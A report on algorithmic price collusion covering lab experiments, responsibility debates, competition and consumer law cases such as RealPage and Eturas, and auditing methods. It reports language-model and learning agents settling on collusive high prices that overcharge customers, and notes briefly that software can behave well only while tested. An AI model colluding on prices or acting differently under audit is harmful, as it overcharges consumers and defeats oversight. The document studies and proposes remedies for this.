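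People had full control of their rules in this experiment, and Hillenbrand and colleagues argue that this control is what allows a supplier to influence prices through advice and defaults. In the recommendation experiment by Normann and colleagues, people could change their minds every round and often spoiled a profitable pattern. In this experiment, people committed to a rule for 50 periods, much as a small seller sets up a repricing tool and leaves it to run. An approval screen at a real firm could encourage either kind of behaviour, depending on how often people can act and what they see beforehand.

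The researchers then had language models write the rules. The models received no advice about price wars and were told to maximise their own profit. Llama 3.3, an older model, produced lower prices than people had produced without advice. Two newer models, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5, produced higher prices, especially when they reasoned at length before answering. In this reasoning mode, GLM-5 charged more than any human group. It mostly started high and then matched the other seller, close to the rule the dashboard had recommended to people.

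Results were less extreme when different models faced each other. Across 75 mixed and same-model pairs, the average price was 3.55, close to the 3.43 that people charged without advice. In the 15 pairs where both models used a reasoning mode, the average was 5.20. People can therefore still keep prices lower than the models that might replace them would, even if a dashboard can lead them to charge more.

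### One person among many algorithms

Most real markets will probably mix sellers who price by hand with sellers who use software. Laboratory studies of such markets have produced conflicting results. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) cites experiments by Normann and Sternberg and by Werner in which prices rose as more sellers used algorithms. It also cites one by Schauer and Schnurr in which prices could be lower in mixed markets than in all-human ones because sellers had trouble coordinating. The experimenters decided who used an algorithm in all three, but in another study Normann and colleagues let participants choose.

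Collina and colleagues model what happens when one seller stops using an algorithm. *N* sellers offer the same product at prices between 0 and 1, and the cheapest makes the sale. They have no costs, so the competitive price is close to 0. At first, AI agents set every price and form an equilibrium, in which no seller can gain by changing its strategy alone. Prices in this equilibrium can be as high as 1. Then one seller starts setting its price by hand, using a *no-regret* strategy. Over many rounds, this strategy earns about as much as the best fixed price would have earned against rivals' actual prices.

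A person who overrides the algorithm and switches to a no-regret strategy collects a substantial share of the money in the market, however many rivals there are. But the switch can't raise the person's profit much, because the agents were in equilibrium before it. In a large market, a typical seller earns only a small part of the total profit, so the person's profit must stay small after the switch. A substantial share of the market's money can be that small only if the market price falls.

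If the seller who switches was earning no more than the median profit, the average market price afterwards is at most

(ln N + 1) / N

With two sellers this limit is 0.85, which hardly protects customers. It falls to 0.52 with five sellers and 0.33 with ten. If *M* sellers switch, the limit is M/e^(M−1) regardless of what they were earning before. That is about 0.74 when two switch, 0.41 when three do and 0.09 when five do.

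Real people may not follow a no-regret strategy. In the mixed markets that Normann and colleagues observed, about 27% of people without the algorithm consistently charged the high price alongside it, and the people who wrote rules on a dashboard often chose not to undercut. Undercutting one rival also matters less when products differ, because the cheapest seller doesn't win every customer.

The result changes if the agents can adapt to which sellers are human. Collina and colleagues show that prices can then stay high after a person takes over, no matter how many sellers there are. The algorithm in the Düsseldorf and Potsdam laboratories couldn't adapt in this way because it followed the same policy against everyone, and people who had practised against it knew how it would respond.

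## Who is responsible for a price that no person set?

Suppose the agents at the two lamp shops settle at €40, when competition would have led to €30. Each shop sells 30 lamps a week, so its customers pay an extra €300 a week for them. Neither manager chose €40, and neither knew that the other shop's software had also stopped undercutting. It isn't obvious who should be held responsible for the extra €300, or whether anyone has broken a law.

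### The argument that nobody is to blame

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can cause harm for which it would be unfair to blame anyone. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. A machine that learns while in use changes its own behaviour, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
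3. It is therefore unfair to blame either of them for what it does in that case.
4. People will keep using such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

If all four are true, harms that are no one's fault will become more common. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own parameters since delivery. Matthias thinks a proof that the system works well on average doesn't help, because it doesn't rule out the mistake that happened. He adds that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so a more careful programmer could not have removed them all.

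A self-learning pricing agent fits this description, since new sales keep changing its parameters and it has to try some bad prices to learn. Matthias also argues that people can't supervise a machine that works too fast for them or has more information than they do. The fashion platform with 17,000 pricing decisions a day had both problems.

### What the firm chose

The fourth step is weaker for prices than for Matthias's own examples, which include planetary exploration and medical diagnosis. Without a learning system, some patients might go undiagnosed, but a shop can still price a lamp by hand or with a written rule, though it may earn less. A shop that uses a learning agent has therefore accepted a loss of control that it could have avoided. Matthias notes that a society may adopt a risky technology because the overall benefits outweigh the risks. When shops use learning agents to price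 lamps, however, the shops get the extra profit while their customers bear the risk.

The shop also chose the software's objective. The lift in Matthias's example failed at its task, but the lamp software succeeded, earning €900 a week instead of €800. An owner who asks for the highest possible profit can hardly call a profitable price an accident. That excuse is more convincing for a malfunction, such as a lamp priced at €3, although a minimum price would have prevented that.

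Finally, each shop keeps the extra €100 a week, which is a better reason to make the shop pay than to blame it. People who receive a bank transfer by mistake have done nothing wrong, but they still have to return the money. Likewise, a firm may owe its customers compensation, an explanation or a change to its software even if nobody there deserves blame.

These replies shift the question from the price to the earlier decision to delegate it, where responsibility requires less foresight. No one could have predicted €40, but economists have been publishing experiments in which learning sellers keep prices high since at least 2020, so a large retailer could have known about the risk. Part of the gap remains because the shop sees its profit of €900 but not the €30 price that competition would have produced, so it may honestly not know that its customers are overpaying. This excuse is stronger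 for a small shop that rents its software than for a retailer with its own economists.

### Blame at the approval screen

Automation can also lead people to blame someone who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A person who serves as a moral crumple zone takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system's reputation.

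One of her cases is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. In the days after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the car's software had misclassified the pedestrian. Uber's self-driving mode had also disabled the car's built-in safety features, which would probably have stopped it in time. Elish argues that early blame fell on the nearest person and passed over the people who had designed the system and the driver's job. She doesn't argue that the driver was innocent, since the driver may have been looking at a phone.

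Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators mostly escaped blame because they could not see the error, and by the time the press reported it, months of inquiries had traced it to the manufacturer. She argues that moral crumple zones are more likely immediately after a highly publicised accident.

If Elish's findings about accidents also apply to prices, a pricing manager is most at risk of blame when a price is absurd and the public notices at once. A manager who approved a batch of 500 prices that included a €3 lamp has officially accepted that price. If the lamp is priced at €40, the price looks normal, so people are less likely to blame anyone. Elish studied how the press and the public saw accidents, mainly in the United States, and did not cover legal liability or pricing.

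She does describe a mechanism that a software contract could reproduce. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. A vendor that sells "recommendations" can make a similar argument, because the client's own staff accepted every bad price.

### Developer, vendor, manager and board

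The developers of a learning algorithm know the most about how it behaves in general, but little about the market for lamps. They may choose how quickly it stops exploring, which affected prices in the simulations. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift that learns without properly advertising its dangers. A developer who has seen an agent keep prices high in tests has a similar duty to warn buyers. Once the agent learns from a shop's own sales, the developer has less control over it.

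A vendor that supplies both shops can see that both prices have risen while costs have stayed the same, even when neither shop knows this. The vendor also chooses the default settings and writes the dashboard's advice, and such advice raised prices in the experiment by Hillenbrand and colleagues. The vendor is therefore often best able to notice a problem and fix it.

The pricing manager can override any price but may have less than two seconds to look at each one. It would be fair to blame a manager who ignored a warning about a lamp priced at €3, but much less fair to blame one who missed a lamp priced at €40 among thousands of plausible prices, because in that case the manager has less control than the title suggests.

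A board knows least about any particular price, but it approved the purchase of the software, set the profit target and decided how many people would check the results. If it never asked for a report on margins, its ignorance is partly its own choice. The CMA warns that individuals involved in anti-competitive behaviour risk fines, disqualification as directors and criminal conviction.

### Why consumer law can usually reach the firm

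Courts can hold a firm liable without settling this argument. Liability under consumer law depends on how the seller treated the customer, and the shop is the seller no matter who or what set the price. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells British firms that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The guidance covers agents that deal with customers, including those that give price information.

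If the shop's agent advertises a lamp as "was €45, now €33" when the lamp has never cost €45, the shop could be liable even though no employee wrote the advert, because offers and price reductions have to be genuine. The shop could also be liable if the agent leaves an unavoidable charge out of the price. A firm that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

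The CMA also advises firms to keep a human in the loop who actively checks that the agent's decisions are correct. A firm that sets thousands of prices a day can't realistically check each one. Elsewhere in the guidance, the CMA recommends regular reviews by someone with appropriate experience, which a large firm could carry out on a sample of its prices.

Consumer law is less useful against the lamp's €40 price, because it mostly prohibits misleading or unfairly pressuring customers, and displaying the price honestly does neither. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the CMA writes that businesses remain responsible for the outcomes of pricing decisions shaped by AI. It also warns of "agentic collusion", in which agents that react to each other weaken competition. Whether such collusion is illegal depends mainly on competition law, which requires more than weakened competition.

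### The agreement requirement

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to agreements that restrain trade. European Union and British law also cover *concerted practices*, in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing, without making a formal agreement. A firm may watch a rival's prices and adapt to them on its own. If the owners of two petrol stations on the same road each decide not to undercut the other, without ever communicating, they have usually broken no rule. A ban on adapting to rivals' prices would be hard to obey, because an owner can't ignore a rival's price sign.

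Similarly, if the two lamp shops bought their pricing agents separately, nobody shared confidential data and no messages passed between them, a prosecutor may have no agreement to point to, even if the agents have learned to keep prices high.

It is much easier to prosecute people who agree first and then use software to carry out the agreement. In a British case from 2016, two online sellers of posters had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and set their repricing software accordingly. The CMA calls such conduct "unambiguously illegal". A shared supplier can also connect rivals who never speak to each other, which lawyers call a *hub-and-spoke* arrangement. British law can treat an exchange of sensitive information through a software provider as illegal, and both the provider and its clients can be liable.

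Existing law would be easier to apply to agents that email each other, as the language models did in the simulated vending business, than to Q-learning agents that don't communicate, because the emails could contain an offer and an acceptance. If a court treated an agent like an employee, it might hold the shop responsible for an agreement that no person there had read. But the CMA makes that comparison in its guidance on consumer law, which a court in a cartel case would not have to follow.

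In the UK, the CMA can also open a market investigation, which may let it fix problems caused by coordination without showing that the firms had an agreement or common understanding. An investigation can change how a market works in future, but customers who have already overpaid don't get refunds from it.

### RealPage

The most prominent case about shared pricing software concerns apartment rents. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and by its own estimate it has at least 80% of the American market for such tools. The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large property managers as defendants in January 2025.

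According to the complaint in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), competing landlords sent RealPage confidential data, including the rents tenants paid after discounts, the length of leases and future occupancy. RealPage updated this data every night, combined it and used it to recommend rents to all of the landlords. A landlord with ten empty flats, for example, has less reason to cut the rent if a building nearby will be almost full next month. Software with data on both buildings can take this into account without showing the landlord the other building's figures.

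The Department of Justice alleged that landlords had unlawfully agreed to share this information and to use the software in a way that aligned their prices. A RealPage executive had said that if enough landlords used the product, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other". RealPage monitored whether landlords followed its recommendations, and its advisers encouraged them to. Many landlords turned on automatic acceptance or similar settings and so, in the department's view, effectively outsourced their pricing. Some of the software's guardrails also tended to push rents up.

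The two sides proposed a settlement in November 2025. Its main terms, as explained in the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), include the following:

- When it generates a rent, the software generally can't use confidential data from competing properties.
- RealPage can train its models on confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
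- The existing models can't use confidential data to distinguish areas smaller than a state, and future ones can't distinguish areas within the country at all.
- RealPage can't stop landlords from rejecting or overriding a recommendation, or make it harder for them.
- Each landlord has to choose its own settings for automatic acceptance.
- Limits on rent increases and decreases have to be symmetrical, and each landlord has to set them individually.
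- A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months.

Under one exception, a landlord without two years of its own data can use figures from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area.

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). It includes no financial penalty and no finding of wrongdoing, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). No court therefore decided whether RealPage and its clients had broken the law.

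Before the judge approved the deal, the American Antitrust Institute, a research and advocacy group, asked the Justice Department how these terms would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules (AAI, 2026). The concern is reasonable, because a model can still learn from last year's data how strongly tenants react to a higher rent, even if it can learn little about next month's empty flats. If many landlords use the same model, their rents may move together even without fresh data from competitors. Each landlord's own vacancies will now have more influence on its rents, though.

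After its settlement with RealPage, the Department of Justice filed papers in July 2026 on a proposed settlement with Willow Bridge, one of the six property managers (Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026)). North Carolina's attorney general confirmed that the state's case was still active after the RealPage settlement (WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*). RealPage argued that its federal settlement had made the states' claims pointless, and a group of states asked the court to reject that argument (Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

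Renters had also sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. In October 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth about $360 million, according to Monterose (2026) in *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*. Strupp (2026) explains in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that the judge also permanently dismissed the claims against the settling companies.

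### Hotels, landlords and travel agents

A law firm's advisory on Mondaq summarises similar cases in which American courts reached different results. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests accused hotels on the Las Vegas Strip of breaking the Sherman Act by licensing the same pricing software. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of their claims. This was the first federal appeals ruling on algorithmic pricing under competition law. The judges found that the licences did not limit any hotel's freedom to price its own rooms, and that separate decisions to buy from the same vendor were not enough for liability.

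The judges said that shared software could still raise concerns if competitors agreed among themselves to use it and follow its prices, or if the software pooled their confidential information and passed it on.

*Duffy v. Yardi* concerns landlords who used software from another company, Yardi. In 2024 a federal court in Washington state ruled that the renters had adequately alleged price-fixing, because they claimed that competing landlords had shared confidential information through a common provider. The court was willing to treat such an agreement as illegal *per se*, meaning the renters would not have to prove that it harmed competition. The ruling allowed the claims to go forward but did not establish that the landlords or Yardi had done what the renters alleged.

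In *Segal v. Amadeus IT Group*, another hotel case, a federal court in Illinois dismissed the plaintiffs' third amended complaint in 2026. The plaintiffs had alleged that the hotels shared aggregated, anonymous information, but the court found that they had not adequately alleged an agreement among the hotels to coordinate prices.

The main European precedent, *Eturas*, involved a much simpler algorithm. In August 2009 the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent travel agencies a message through the system saying that it would limit online discounts to 3%. It then changed the software to apply the cap automatically. Lithuania's competition authority later fined the operator and 30 agencies, although many of the agencies said they had never agreed to anything.

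The EU's Court of Justice ruled in January 2016 that sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it. But if an agency did know about the message, a court could presume that it had taken part in a concerted practice unless it had objected publicly, told the authorities or produced other evidence to rebut the presumption. The case went back to Lithuania's Supreme Administrative Court, which decided it later that year.

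Each of these cases depended on something that connected the sellers, such as pooled data, a common vendor or a message. None concerned separate systems that had learned to keep prices high without a shared supplier.

### Investigations in the UK and the EU

The CMA opened its first major investigation of this kind on 24 February 2026. It suspects that Hilton, IHG and Marriott shared sensitive information through STR, a hotel data tool owned by CoStar, which is also under investigation. The CMA's *Suspected anti-competitive conduct in relation to hotel accommodation services* (2026) scheduled information gathering until August, and the authority had not yet decided whether it had enough evidence to make formal accusations. The case concerns what the hotels knew about each other, and it may end without a ruling on how the law applies to software that learns.

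The law firm Paul Weiss reported in March 2026 that European Commission officials had confirmed several confidential investigations into algorithmic pricing. The Commission was also preparing a study of modern pricing and the risk of collusion. Dutch and Italian authorities had opened investigations into airlines' use of dynamic and algorithmic pricing.

Germany's competition authority prohibited a large online platform from using algorithms to control the prices of independent sellers, on the grounds that the platform was abusing its dominant position. A case based on dominance doesn't require an agreement between competitors, but it works only against a company with a lot of market power.

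### How much depends on the power to refuse a price?

A firm's freedom to reject a recommended price can strongly affect its legal position. The Las Vegas hotels kept that freedom, which helped defeat the claims against them. In the renters' case against RealPage, the federal court in Tennessee allowed the claims to proceed in 2023 but would not treat the arrangement as illegal per se, partly because the landlords had not completely handed over their pricing to the software. The renters would therefore have had to prove that the arrangement did more harm than good to competition.

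In *Eturas*, the agencies could also give discounts above 3%, but only by taking extra technical steps. Having that option didn't clear an agency that knew about the cap and did nothing. Regularly offering larger discounts, however, could count as evidence that the agency had not gone along with the plan.

Mohan (2026), a British lawyer, concludes from two American settlements that competing firms may be found to have coordinated unlawfully even if each can override the shared algorithm. This is advice to clients on how regulators may see such cases, and the settlements set no precedent. But the Justice Department and the FTC have similarly argued in court that competitors who use an algorithm to set common starting prices may break the law even if their final prices differ.

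The two positions are easier to reconcile if one separates following a price from sharing data. A landlord's freedom to refuse a recommended price is good evidence that it didn't agree to follow a common price, but weaker evidence that shared data did no harm. Suppose the software uses competitors' data to recommend a rent of $1,600, and the landlord lowers it to $1,580. If the landlord would have charged $1,500 without those data, the tenant pays $80 more even though a person overrode the recommendation.

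A formal right to refuse can also have little effect in practice. Under the RealPage settlement, a landlord could set the software to accept every change of up to 5% and never review those changes. The landlord would have chosen the limit itself, as the terms require, but none of the rents. In the laboratory experiment by Normann and colleagues, the right to override kept prices low because participants often used it.

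If courts gave too much weight to the right to override prices, firms would have a reason to keep an override that staff have no time to use. A firm could then cite its pricing manager in court as evidence that it makes its own decisions, and later blame the same manager for a bad price. Records of how often staff reject prices, and by how much they change them, would be better evidence of independence than a clause in a contract.

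### Banning certain algorithms

The economist Joseph Harrington proposed a rule that would not require an agreement in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018). He argued that courts look for communication between people because they can't observe a manager's private plan to punish a price cut. If software sets the price, an investigator can examine or test the plan itself. Harrington would therefore prohibit pricing algorithms that keep prices high by rewarding rivals for charging the high price and punishing them for undercutting, whether or not the firms agreed to use such algorithms.

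Researchers would decide what to ban by running learning agents in simulated markets and looking for features that appear when prices end up high but not when prices are competitive. They would then check that banning those features would still let software price efficiently.

Punishment can look like ordinary competition. If one lamp shop cuts its price from €40 to €32.50, the second shop's most profitable reply for that week is about €30.60, so a drop to €30 could be a punishment or a slightly imprecise response. It is more suspicious that the second shop had earlier kept charging €40 when undercutting would have earned it more that week. An investigator would need to test both responses, which requires a good estimate of demand.

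The ban would also miss high prices that involve no punishment, such as those of sellers that misread demand or have stopped trying other prices. As Matthias described, a system that keeps changing can't be fully checked, so a self-learning agent that passes a check in March could fail it in June. Harrington's approach would target the collusion that most resembles a cartel, but researchers would first have to agree on how to recognise it.

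### A duty to foresee and prevent

Another option is to make a firm liable if it could have foreseen that its software might keep prices high and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent this. EU law already has a similar rule for outside contractors. In *VM Remonts* (2016), the Court of Justice ruled that a company can be liable for a service provider's part in a concerted practice if it could reasonably have foreseen the anti-competitive conduct and was prepared to accept the risk. That rule requires coordination between competitors, but the proposed duty would also cover software that learned to keep prices high without any human coordination.

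Such a duty would answer Matthias's argument, because the firm would be liable only for ignoring a known type of risk, not for failing to predict €40. The duty could require steps like those the CMA already suggests for staying within the law, such as auditing the data and statistical methods, stress-testing prompts and adding explicit instructions against collusion.

These precautions are harder for some firms than for others. A small shop can't test its agent against a rival's software, because it has no access to that software. A vendor with many clients can run such tests once for all of them, so it would make sense to put most of the duty on vendors and large firms that build their own systems. Some precautions also cost the seller money, as the instruction not to collude did in the tests by Keppo and colleagues. There is also a risk that firms would respond with paperwork, or with another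 manager whose main job is to approve things.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a firm would pay for the overcharge whether or not it had been careless. This would settle who bears the cost, though not who is to blame. Matthias notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society usually pays for it. In the lamp example, customers pay if no one is liable, and strict liability would move the cost to the shops that made the extra profit.

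The incentive could be strong. Each lamp shop gains €100 a week from charging €40 instead of €30, while its customers overpay by €300. If customers had more than a one-in-three chance of recovering the full €300, the shop's expected payment would exceed its gain. Each shop would then have a reason to check whether its own price was too high, and would no longer benefit from knowing as little as possible about the software.

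But, as with Garra's damages scheme, a court would have to know the competitive price. If the cost of a lamp rose from €10 to €16, the competitive price would rise from €30 to €34, and each shop would sell 36 lamps a week. A court that still used €30 as its benchmark would order each shop to pay €144 a week, even though it had competed honestly. Experts would argue about the right benchmark, and a small shop might settle a bad claim because it couldn't afford the experts.

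Strict liability would also treat owners who use pricing agents more harshly than owners who set prices themselves. Two owners who each decided to stay at €40 without communicating would owe nothing, but they would have to pay if their agents had settled at the same price. Some difference in treatment could be justified if software makes such outcomes more common or more stable, but the evidence from real markets is still limited. Applying strict liability to all pricing agents might also discourage shops from using agents that never raise prices.

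For now, requiring vendors and large firms to take reasonable precautions looks more workable than banning certain algorithms or holding every seller strictly liable. A court would not have to identify a punishment strategy or calculate an exact competitive price, but it would still have to decide which precautions were reasonable. If sellers had taken those precautions and prices stayed high anyway, a regulator could still use a market investigation to change the market without first finding someone to blame.

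## What can be checked when nobody checks each price?

If the law required reasonable precautions, someone would have to decide what those are. A shop with thousands of prices can't go back to approving each one, but it can check the software before using it, limit and monitor what it does, and keep records for later review. Authorities and outside researchers can run their own tests. The two lamp shops charging €40 are the hardest case for all of them, because nothing about that price looks wrong.

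### Checks before the software sets a price

One of the simplest controls is a list of the inputs the software may use. The CMA tells firms to make sure that rivals' confidential information doesn't influence their prices, even indirectly. A firm that could reasonably expect its software to draw on such information may be breaking the law even if the vendor never disclosed it. A shop should therefore check the columns in its own data and also ask its vendor where the model's data come from.

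A list can exclude ethnicity or a rival's stock levels from an agent's inputs, but not every proxy for them. Some researchers would also restrict public information, such as rivals' prices. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) supports this idea, finding that when sellers change their prices at different times, collusion depends strongly on what the algorithms base their prices on. An agent without access to a rival's price can't directly punish a price cut. But it may misread demand, as the two lamp shops did when they ignored each other's prices and still ended up at €40.

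A review of the objective should cover the quantity the software maximises, the period it covers and the costs it uses. The fashion platform whose margins rose for 21 days before its sales collapsed might have benefited from a longer period. Mistakes in costs are easy to overlook. If someone enters the lamp's cost as €16 instead of €10, the software charges €33 instead of €30. The shop earns only €18 a week less than it would at the right price, and the mistake doesn't show in the sales figures because the shop sells 34 lamps, exactly as the software predicts. A reviewer would find the wrong cost but would approve an instruction to maximise profit, which is all the agents needed to reach €40.

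A shop can use a simulated market to test whether its pricing agent settles above the competitive price. It could run the agent against a copy of itself, against a seller that always undercuts, and against one that never reacts. The tester knows the competitive price because they write the demand formula. If the agent and its copy settle at €40 when competition would give €30, the shop has found the problem before any customer pays the higher price.

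Passing such a trial proves much less. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, point out that testers can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs a pricing system might receive, and that real markets may differ from simulated ones. Software can also behave well only when it is being tested, as Volkswagen's did for emissions. Reading the source code instead would require expensive experts, could expose trade secrets and would reveal little about how a neural network will behave.

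### Limits, alerts and a way back

Once the software is running, a minimum price of €20 and a maximum of €45 would stop a €3 lamp or a $23 million textbook, but not a €40 lamp. A lower maximum could stop that too, but the shop would have to know the right price already and raise the maximum whenever costs went up.

Limits on how fast a price can change catch sudden faults but can allow large increases over time. A limit of 2% a day lets a price rise by 81% in 30 days. A second limit, such as 10% over four weeks, prevents this. Such limits also delay changes the shop needs, and at Zalando they may have left managers to make deep discounts that the software could not.

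Alerts let the shop ask a person to approve only unusual prices. On the platform with 17,000 pricing decisions a day, if one in 500 is wrong, as assumed earlier, there are 34 wrong prices a day. If an alert flags 90% of the wrong prices and 2% of the right ones, a reviewer gets about 31 real mistakes and 339 false alarms. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them takes about three hours, compared with 142 hours for checking every price.

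Approval by exception is therefore feasible, but it has weaknesses. Only one alert in 12 flags a real mistake, so the reviewer may get used to clicking "approve". The old price also has to stay in force until the reviewer decides. And because alerts are triggered by unusual prices, a fault that affects many products slightly can go undetected.

A random sample helps with such faults. If 10% of prices are too high, a sample of 100 will contain about ten of them, although the reviewer still has to recognise them. A sample that size will probably miss rare mistakes. If one price in 500 is wrong, it has only an 18% chance of including any. Alerts on totals also help. At €40, the lamp's margin is €30 instead of €20, although its cost hasn't changed. A monthly report on margins would show this even if every daily change looked small.

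When something goes wrong, the shop needs a way to reverse price changes as well as a stop button. If the software has just cut the lamp to €3, stopping it leaves the lamp at €3. The shop can correct this with a saved set of earlier prices or a fallback rule such as cost plus €20. With a learning agent, it also has to restore the earlier parameters and mark the sales made during the fault, or the agent may learn from those sales and repeat the mistake. Restoring prices doesn't recover lamps that have already shipped, and the old prices may be too low if costs have risen since.

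### Records that reproduce a price

A useful log lets someone work out months later why a customer saw €33.40. For each price, it should record the inputs, the model version and parameters, the objective and the cost. It should also record the model's proposed price separately from the price the customer saw, along with any guardrail or override that changed it. Otherwise an investigator can't distinguish a model that proposed €45 from one that proposed €90 and was capped at €45.

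With these records, the investigator can run the same version on the same inputs. If the result is €31 instead of €33.40, something is missing from the log. The investigator can also change one input, such as the postcode, and see how the price would have differed. If the software chooses prices partly at random, the log must also include the probability of each price and the random number used to choose it. Language models are harder to rerun because a vendor may withdraw the version the shop used. The shop should therefore at least keep the full prompt and output.

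A log is useful only if someone reads it. It can show how a price came about and who changed it, but not whether the price was reasonable.

### Shapley values

Explanation tools summarise how a model arrived at its output, often using *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a total among its contributors. Suppose a visitor using a phone at 11 pm sees the lamp at €36, when the average price is €30. The model's expected price is €32 if we know only that the visitor is on a phone, and €31 if we know only that it is after 10 pm.

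| Order in which we learn the facts | Phone adds | Late hour adds |
|---|---|---|
| Phone first | €2 | €4 |
| Late hour first | €5 | €1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | €3.50 | €2.50 |

The two values add up to €6, the gap between this price and the average. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists this among the properties that set Shapley values apart from other ways of dividing the credit. The general formula for feature *i* is

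φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *d* is the number of features, *S* is a set of features that doesn't include *i*, |S| is the number of features in *S*, and v(S) is the expected price when we know only the features in *S*. The sum runs over every such set. With 20 features there are more than a million sets to consider, so software usually estimates the values.

The answer also depends on how the tool fills in unknown features. For example, the shop charges €32 in North and €28 in South, and group A makes up 80% of the people in North and 20% in South. An auditor adds a column for group, which the model doesn't use, and asks for an explanation of the €32 that a group A customer in North pays. One version of the method fills in an unknown postcode from the whole population and attributes all of the €2 above the average price to postcode. Another fills it in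 from people in the same group, who mostly live in North, and attributes €1.40 to postcode and €0.60 to group.

Both calculations are correct. The first describes only the model, while the second also reflects who lives where. But a firm that chooses which version to use can decide whether group appears in its explanation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists this sensitivity to correlated features among the method's known limitations.

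Whichever version the firm uses, a Shapley value doesn't justify the price. The €3.50 means that this model charges more when the visitor is on a phone, not that phone users cost more to serve, that using a phone makes people willing to pay more, or that charging them more is fair. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) also warns firms that the estimates may not match what the model computes and can change from one run to the next. A legal commentary on cdbf.ch, a Swiss banking-law site, adds that there is no known correct answer to check such explanations against.

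Explanations may also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested eight versions of Shapley values on 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who reviewed 3,735 cases. No version improved their accuracy over seeing no explanation, but explanations consistently increased their confidence. Unlike fraud cases, most prices have no right answer, so a pricing manager would find it even harder to notice that an explanation hadn't helped.

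Legal experts also had trouble with such tools. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed them several kinds of explanation for an automated loan decision, which they found hard to understand and lacking in information. The study was small, with nine questionnaires and six interviews.

### Models that people can read

A firm can avoid some of these problems by using a model simple enough to read directly. *Learning to Price* (Sethuraman and Lakshminarayanan, 2026), presented at the autonomous agents conference AAMAS, describes a model that learns a price for each attribute and adds them up. In one example with three smartphones, more storage adds 14.69 to the price, a better camera 17.78 and a better display 24.30. The phone with the better camera and display costs 42.08, and the one with more storage and the better camera costs 32.47. The difference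 of 9.61 is the price of the better display minus the price of the extra storage.

An error in the paper also demonstrates the advantage. In another example, the camera costs 5.71 and the display 6.11, but the table prices the phone with both at 32.81 instead of 11.82. A reader can find that mistake with a calculator, which would be impossible with a typical neural network. People can still misread readable numbers, though. In a third example, the camera contributes most to what customers will pay, according to the text, but the table gives the display a much higher price.

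The firm can set a minimum and maximum for each attribute, so a manager could cap what the display adds to any phone's price. The software learns by shifting all the attribute prices slightly in a random direction and observing how revenue changes. The software did better than two other algorithms in simulated markets, including after sudden changes in demand, but the simulations were built largely on the researchers' own demand model. In real records for 39,021 grocery products, adding up attribute prices accounted for 60–80% of the variation in price. This suggests that the formula suits many existing prices, but not that a shop using it would earn as much as with a more complex model.

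Like the lasso, such a model can't find combinations of features on its own. This may benefit a firm worried about unexplained groups of customers. However, two readable models can settle at a collusive price of €40 as easily as two unreadable ones.

### Questioning a frozen policy

To look for collusion, an authority needs to know how a seller's pricing software would respond to prices that a rival hasn't charged yet. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) proposes making a frozen copy of each seller's pricing policy and recording the price it would set after every possible combination of last period's prices. The auditor then draws an arrow from each combination to the one the policies would produce next.

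With two sellers and three possible prices, there are nine price combinations. In a competitive market, all nine can lead straight to both sellers charging the low price. If the sellers sustain a high price by punishing price cuts, most combinations lead first to a price war and only then back to the high price. The audit looks for this bottleneck, which doesn't require the source code, the sellers' costs or an estimate of demand.

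Eschenbaum and Meylahn tested the idea on 1,800 pairs of Q-learning agents, with 15 prices available to each agent. The size of the bottleneck correlated with the agents' profit gain at 0.67. Among the most collusive pairs, a single price combination typically lay on the return path from 223 of the 224 others. Bottleneck size is useful for deciding where to look, but there is no established cut-off between innocent and suspicious graphs. A bottleneck also doesn't prove that the threat works, since many of the agents that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso studied also started a price war when a rival *raised* its price.

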